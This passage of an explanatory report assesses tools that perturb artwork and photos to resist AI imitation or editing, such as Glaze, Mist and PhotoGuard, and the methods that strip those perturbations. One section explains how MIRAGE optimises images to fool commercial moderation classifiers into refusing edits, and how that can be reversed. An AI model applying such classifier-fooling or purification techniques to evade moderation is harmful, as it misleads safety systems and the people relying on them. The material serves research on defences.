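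Purifiers can also improve after a protected image is published. In most of the off-the-shelf case studies, newer and larger models removed protections better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 did. An owner can publish a new version with a stronger perturbation, but cannot recall copies others have already saved.

The computing time needed for purification gives image owners some protection, mostly against large-scale use. EditorClean takes about a minute per image on a consumer graphics card, so someone could purify four portraits in about four minutes. A training set of 600 million images would take about 10 million hours. A company would be more likely to rely on the resizing it already does, or to use a detector such as LightShed to find the perturbed images and purify only those.

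## Human judgement and tests on deployed systems

Human raters agree that perturbing an artist's pictures makes the artist's style harder to copy, but not on how much harder, especially when the imitator cleans the pictures first. Perturbations that work on open models barely affect large commercial image editors. One newer method does stop these editors, by making the service refuse the picture rather than spoiling the edit.

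### What artists thought of Glaze

Glaze's developers considered professional artists the only reliable judges of whether a model has copied a style. They surveyed 1,156 artists reached through artists' own networks, and 151 of them took a longer second survey.

In each task, a rater saw four original works by one artist and four pictures from a model trained to imitate that artist. The rater scored Glaze's protection on a five-point scale from "not successful at all" to "very successful", and *Glaze* reports the share who chose one of the top two points. The imitations covered 4 current and 9 historical artists under 23 conditions, with at least ten raters for each imitation.

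| Model that imitated the style | Artists imitated | Protection rated successful, no Glaze | Protection rated successful, with Glaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Current | 4.6% | 94.3% |
| Stable Diffusion | Historical | 4.2% | 93.3% |
| DALL·E-mega | Current | 31.9% | 97.4% |
| DALL·E-mega | Historical | 29.8% | 96.8% |
| scenario.gg | Current | 6.2% | 92.5% |
| scenario.gg | Historical | 7.2% | 92.1% |

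The last two rows are from a test on Scenario.gg, a commercial service that trained a model on pictures its customers uploaded. The researchers did not know which model it used, but *Glaze* cites the service as an example of what people had built with Stable Diffusion, so the perturbations may not have had to transfer to a very different model.

The measure counts any poor imitation as a success for Glaze, whatever caused it. In the DALL·E-mega rows, almost a third of raters called the protection successful when none had been applied, presumably because this weaker model imitated the artists badly. Counting these as successes is reasonable from an artist's point of view, but it makes the tests of countermeasures hard to interpret. When the imitator added noise to the training pictures or compressed them, the success rate stayed above 87 per cent, partly because a model trained on noisy pictures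 produces noisy pictures.

The raters also had a stake in the result, which may have inclined them to judge that Glaze worked. Over 88 per cent wanted to use it themselves, and 97 per cent expected AI imitation to reduce some artists' job security. But they also knew much better than most people what makes a style recognisable.

The surveys also asked artists whether they would post perturbed versions of their work. More than 92 per cent were willing to do so at the usual LPIPS budget of 0.05, and about a third would accept a budget of 0.2, at which the perturbation is clearly visible. Many explained that they already added watermarks or posted at low resolution.

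### A comparison with copies of unprotected art

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested how closely an imitator who has only protected pictures can match one who has clean pictures. They used Glaze 1.1.1 at its highest setting, and Mist and Anti-DreamBooth with a perturbation budget of 8/255. For each of five contemporary and five historical artists, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures and generated images from ten prompts, such as "a golden apple".

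The raters, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw examples of the artist's work and two generated images, one from a model trained on protected pictures and one from a model trained on clean ones. They chose the image with the higher quality and, separately, the one that better fitted the artist's style. Five people judged each pair. Answers in a pilot study were barely better than chance, so the researchers added training examples and kept only raters who got at least 80 per cent of the control questions right.

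The table gives the percentage of votes for the image made from the protected pictures, first for quality and then for style. If the protection made no difference, both numbers would be about 50. The columns show what the imitator did to the protected pictures or the generation process. IMPRESS++ is a more elaborate version of IMPRESS. Noisy upscaling adds Gaussian noise to each picture, then enlarges it with a diffusion model trained on noisy images.

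| Tool | Nothing | Gaussian noise | DiffPure | IMPRESS++ | Noisy upscaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | 22 / 31 | 30 / 35 | 32 / 38 | 35 / 28 | 39 / 42 |
| Mist | 9 / 19 | 21 / 35 | 36 / 37 | 37 / 32 | 43 / 44 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 12 / 22 | 21 / 31 | 27 / 31 | 32 / 29 | 45 / 44 |

All three tools did real damage when the imitator took no countermeasures. Noisy upscaling, done with software that anyone can download, removed most of that damage.

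When noisy upscaling was used against Glaze, raters still preferred the copy of unprotected art about three times in five. Hönig and colleagues therefore overstate the result for single methods when they say that their best methods produce images that are, on average, indistinguishable from copies of unprotected art.

Their claim rests partly on a "best of four" score, which takes the most successful of the four countermeasures for each prompt and ranges from 51 to 62 per cent. But the votes that select the winner also determine its score, so lucky votes push the score up. If all four methods matched the clean baseline and every vote were an independent coin toss, the best of four would average about 72 per cent. A score just above 50 therefore doesn't show that the protection has gone. Taking the best of four still has some practical value, because an imitator can make several attempts and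 keep the best.

### Why the two studies disagree

Glaze's raters judged whether the protection had succeeded, while the later study's raters compared two imitations, either of which might be poor. Hönig and colleagues argue that this difference cannot explain the gap. By Glaze's figures, imitation fails about 4 per cent of the time with clean pictures and succeeds about 6 per cent of the time with protected ones. An imitation made from protected pictures should beat one made from clean pictures only if the first succeeds or the second fails, which should happen at most 10 per cent of the time. Without any countermeasure, imitations from protected pictures won 22 per cent of the votes on quality and 31 per cent on style.

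This argument assumes that both groups of raters had similar standards. A rater who sees no difference has to guess, which moves the result towards 50 per cent, and people without artistic training probably miss more differences. Hönig and colleagues wanted to recruit artists as raters, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that might expose weaknesses in the tools. They argue that lay opinion matters anyway, because lay people buy art. Several artists in Glaze's survey said they could spot flaws in the imitations but doubted the public would.

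The fine-tuning software also mattered. Glaze's developers shared their training script, which used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although their paper says version 2.1. In example pictures by one artist, Glaze worked well against that script but much less well against a standard script from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The developers' script also made worse imitations from clean pictures. The two versions of Stable Diffusion share an encoder, so the perturbation should have changed the latent codes in the same way. The difference must come from how the denoiser was trained on those codes, which an artist cannot control.

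Finally, the clean-up happened at a different stage. Glaze's developers trained a model on noisy or compressed pictures and then tried to repair the images it generated, after the model had already learned from the damaged pictures. In noisy upscaling, the imitator repairs the pictures before training.

### The reply and later versions of Glaze

The Glaze team responded to IMPRESS, an earlier removal method, in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They objected mainly that IMPRESS had little effect for artists who were not already well known to the model. That objection does not apply to noisy upscaling, which did about as well for contemporary artists (43.5 per cent) as for historical ones (42.2 per cent).

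The Glaze Project, the University of Chicago group that maintains Glaze, accepts in its reply to the 2024 study that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. It argues that the method also destroys part of the original, because the diffusion model replaces many of the artist's pixels with guesses. It says flat, smooth styles are the most vulnerable, while faces and heavily textured art lose their detail along with the perturbation.

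A small test by Hönig and colleagues counts against the claim of serious degradation. They applied noisy upscaling to clean originals by six of the artists and asked raters to compare the results with the originals. Raters preferred the processed version 50 per cent of the time for quality and 48 per cent for style. The test used only two works per artist, so it could easily have missed a problem with a particular kind of texture. The Glaze Project acknowledges that its first tests used its own version of the attack, and that the researchers' code produced better images.

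Glaze 2.1 includes changes meant to resist noisy upscaling. In its reply, the Glaze Project says this version gives stronger protection and shows sample images, but it reports no new rating study. The evidence against version 2.0 is also limited, because Hönig and colleagues tested it, and a newer version of Mist, on one cartoonist's work and judged the results by eye. They found that noisy upscaling still allowed almost perfect imitation.

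### Commercial editors

Commercial editors hide their weights, so a picture's owner cannot compute a gradient. The owner also cannot see what happens to the picture before the edit. In June 2026, *MIRAGE* tested protective perturbations on three commercial editors: OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and xAI's Grok Imagine. It used 148 pictures of up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The researchers optimised the older kinds of perturbation on a small open version of FLUX.2. These included TDAE and BlurGuard, which were designed to transfer to other models.

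For the older methods, the table gives the share of edits that a vision-language model judged to have failed. For MIRAGE's own perturbation, it gives the share of requests that the service refused.

| Editor | PhotoGuard, full-diffusion attack | PhotoGuard, encoder attack | TDAE | BlurGuard | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image | 7.4% | 12.8% | 14.2% | 9.5% | 100.0% |
| Gemini | 10.8% | 5.4% | 12.2% | 8.8% | 88.5% |
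| Grok | 2.0% | 2.0% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 94.0% |

Even the small numbers probably overstate how well the older methods work. The judge counted an edit of a general scene as a failure if it missed part of the instruction or changed something else, and an editor can make those mistakes on a clean picture. The results include no failure rate for clean pictures for comparison.

It is unclear why the older perturbations failed. Heavy shrinking is an unlikely cause, since the pictures were already fairly small. A difference in encoders is more likely. The same perturbations did degrade edits by the open FLUX model, and perturbations made on Stable Diffusion 1.5 had already been weaker on Stable Diffusion 3.

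### Making the service refuse

MIRAGE's perturbation targets the moderation system that checks a picture before the service edits it. If the system flags the picture as prohibited, for example as sexually explicit, the service refuses the request. The owner therefore perturbs an innocent photograph until a classifier labels it as prohibited.

The owner cannot see the commercial classifiers either, so *MIRAGE* uses eight open models in their place. Most of them turn pictures into vectors, as CLIP does. If $F_i$ is one of these models and $T$ is a small set of prohibited pictures and phrases, the perturbation solves

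$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 16/255}\;\sum_i\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{y\in T}\cos\left(F_i(x+\delta),\,F_i(y)\right).$$

One of the eight is a moderation model, and its score for unsafe content replaces the cosine. The optimiser applies the objective to the whole picture and to random crops. At a budget of 8/255, adding the crops raised Grok's refusal rate on pictures of people from 17 to 75 per cent. A full run takes 5,000 updates, or about 15 minutes on a data-centre GPU.

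MIRAGE normally makes the service stop before any editing begins, whereas PhotoGuard lets the editor run and tries to make the result unusable. PhotoGuard therefore depends on how that editor encodes and denoises the picture. The refusal MIRAGE triggers does not depend on the instruction, and the experiment does not test whether the editor itself could have edited the picture successfully. Someone who runs an open model without a moderation system can edit the picture as usual.

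The results also count against a purely geometric explanation. All the perturbations in the table had the same budget and should have moved the pictures about equally far from the natural-image manifold, but the services edited most of the pictures with older perturbations and refused most of those with MIRAGE's. Refusals also depended heavily on the target concept. In a test on 48 pictures of people, Gemini refused all of them when the perturbation imitated sexual content, but only 27 per cent when it imitated violence. Grok refused 96 per cent when the perturbation imitated violence. The outcome depended on what content the classifier detected and how strictly the service treated that content.

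Moderation classifiers may be easier to attack than image-editing models because different companies train them to recognise much the same things. Wu and colleagues' attack on commercial captioning services fits this pattern, since it also changed what a model recognised in an image.

In tests on the pictures of people, GPT-Image, Gemini and Grok still refused every protected picture after blurring, JPEG compression, halving the size or a simulated screenshot. A crop for social media, combined with sharpening and a change of contrast, lowered the refusal rate to between 73 and 77 per cent. Purifying the picture with an open diffusion model lowered it to 56 per cent for GPT-Image, 65 for Gemini and 78 for Grok. An imitator who ran the same kind of optimisation in reverse, using four open models and 2,000 updates, lowered it to between 6 and 11 per cent, although some of the resulting edits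 no longer looked like the same person.

The protection is much weaker at smaller perturbation budgets. At 4/255, GPT-Image refused half the pictures of people, and the other two services refused fewer than a quarter. The services can change without notice, and Grok's refusal rate fluctuated significantly within June 2026.

*MIRAGE* argues that companies will tolerate some false refusals because letting harmful content through is worse for them. Even if so, a company could train its classifier on perturbed pictures without changing the editor. And if an owner perturbs a family photograph so that classifiers flag it as sexually explicit, a social network's moderation might remove it.

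### Use outside the laboratory

Glaze became available in March 2023, and the paper *Glaze* reports more than 740,000 downloads by that June. The University of Cambridge later gave a figure of almost nine million for Glaze and Nightshade combined. Neither figure measures how many perturbed pictures are online or how many artists use the tools regularly, since one person may download several versions. In August 2023, the developers added WebGlaze, a free, invitation-only web service for artists who work on phones or lack a suitable computer.

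The Glaze Project's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* lists 2.2 as the current version and support for newer graphics cards as its main change.

The Glaze Project tells artists that Glaze is "not a permanent solution" and that it works less well, or not at all, for styles the base model already knows. The project's list of known attacks includes only IMPRESS and noisy upscaling, and omits LightShed. Soon after Glaze's release, Spawning said in *We tested Glaze art cloaking* that it seemed to have bypassed the tool, though Spawning runs a competing scheme in which artists opt out of AI training.

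Other advice to artists has no such warnings. SugarRhi~'s October 2026 Substack post, *AI NEEDS OUR DATA TO SURVIVE*, recommends Nightshade for poisoning image training and PhotoGuard for protecting photographs from AI manipulation. MIRAGE had already tested PhotoGuard and found that it did almost nothing against three of the leading commercial editors.

Many artists are looking for other kinds of protection. CNN's *Artists quitting Instagram, Facebook over AI fears* (2026) describes artists who have stopped posting on Meta's platforms or are considering it, including some who are turning to Patreon or Substack. The British watercolourist Matty Burnham found an account that made AI versions of his paintings and listed them on fake profiles. According to InternetUA's *Художники йдуть із Facebook та Instagram* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of CNN's report, Meta indefinitely postponed new terms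 on the use of artists' work after protests, including a campaign to stop posting. A perturbation might worsen AI copies of paintings like Burnham's, but it cannot remove fake profiles or change a platform's terms.

There seems to be no documented case of Glaze or Nightshade images degrading a commercial model outside an experiment, so claims that artists have already poisoned commercial models lack support. The absence of documented cases is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because companies rarely publish their training data or describe failed training runs. A company that detected and dropped the images would also leave no visible trace.

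### Higher costs or false security

The best argument for imperfect protection is that it makes misuse harder. The Glaze Project compares its tool to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though people keep finding ways around them. The rating study by its critics partly supports this argument. Imitators who did nothing about the perturbation got noticeably worse results against all three protection tools, and many imitators may not bother to do more.

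However, anyone who does bother to remove the perturbations needs little extra effort. Noisy upscaling needs no new software and no access to the model's weights, and an imitator has to clean only about 20 pictures. Removing MIRAGE's perturbation took fewer updates and fewer models than making it. Glaze also differs from a virus scanner because updating it can't protect pictures that people have already saved.

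The Glaze Project describes its critics as saying that imperfect protection is worse than none. Hönig and colleagues make a more conditional claim, that artists who trust the tools may publish work they would otherwise have held back, and so end up worse off. Artists also cannot check how well a tool protects their own style. With Glaze and noisy upscaling, the share of style votes for the imitation ranged from 30 per cent for one artist to 58 per cent for another.

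Which argument is stronger depends on what an artist would do without the tool. Someone who has to post work to find customers loses only some time and a little picture quality by perturbing it, and may deter casual imitators. But an artist who would otherwise keep the work offline takes a real risk by relying on the perturbation. Both kinds seem to be common. In Glaze's survey, over 95 per cent of artists posted their work online, and 53 per cent of those expected to remove some of it or post less because of AI imitation. The surveys did not measure whether having Glaze led artists to post more, which the false-security argument depends on.
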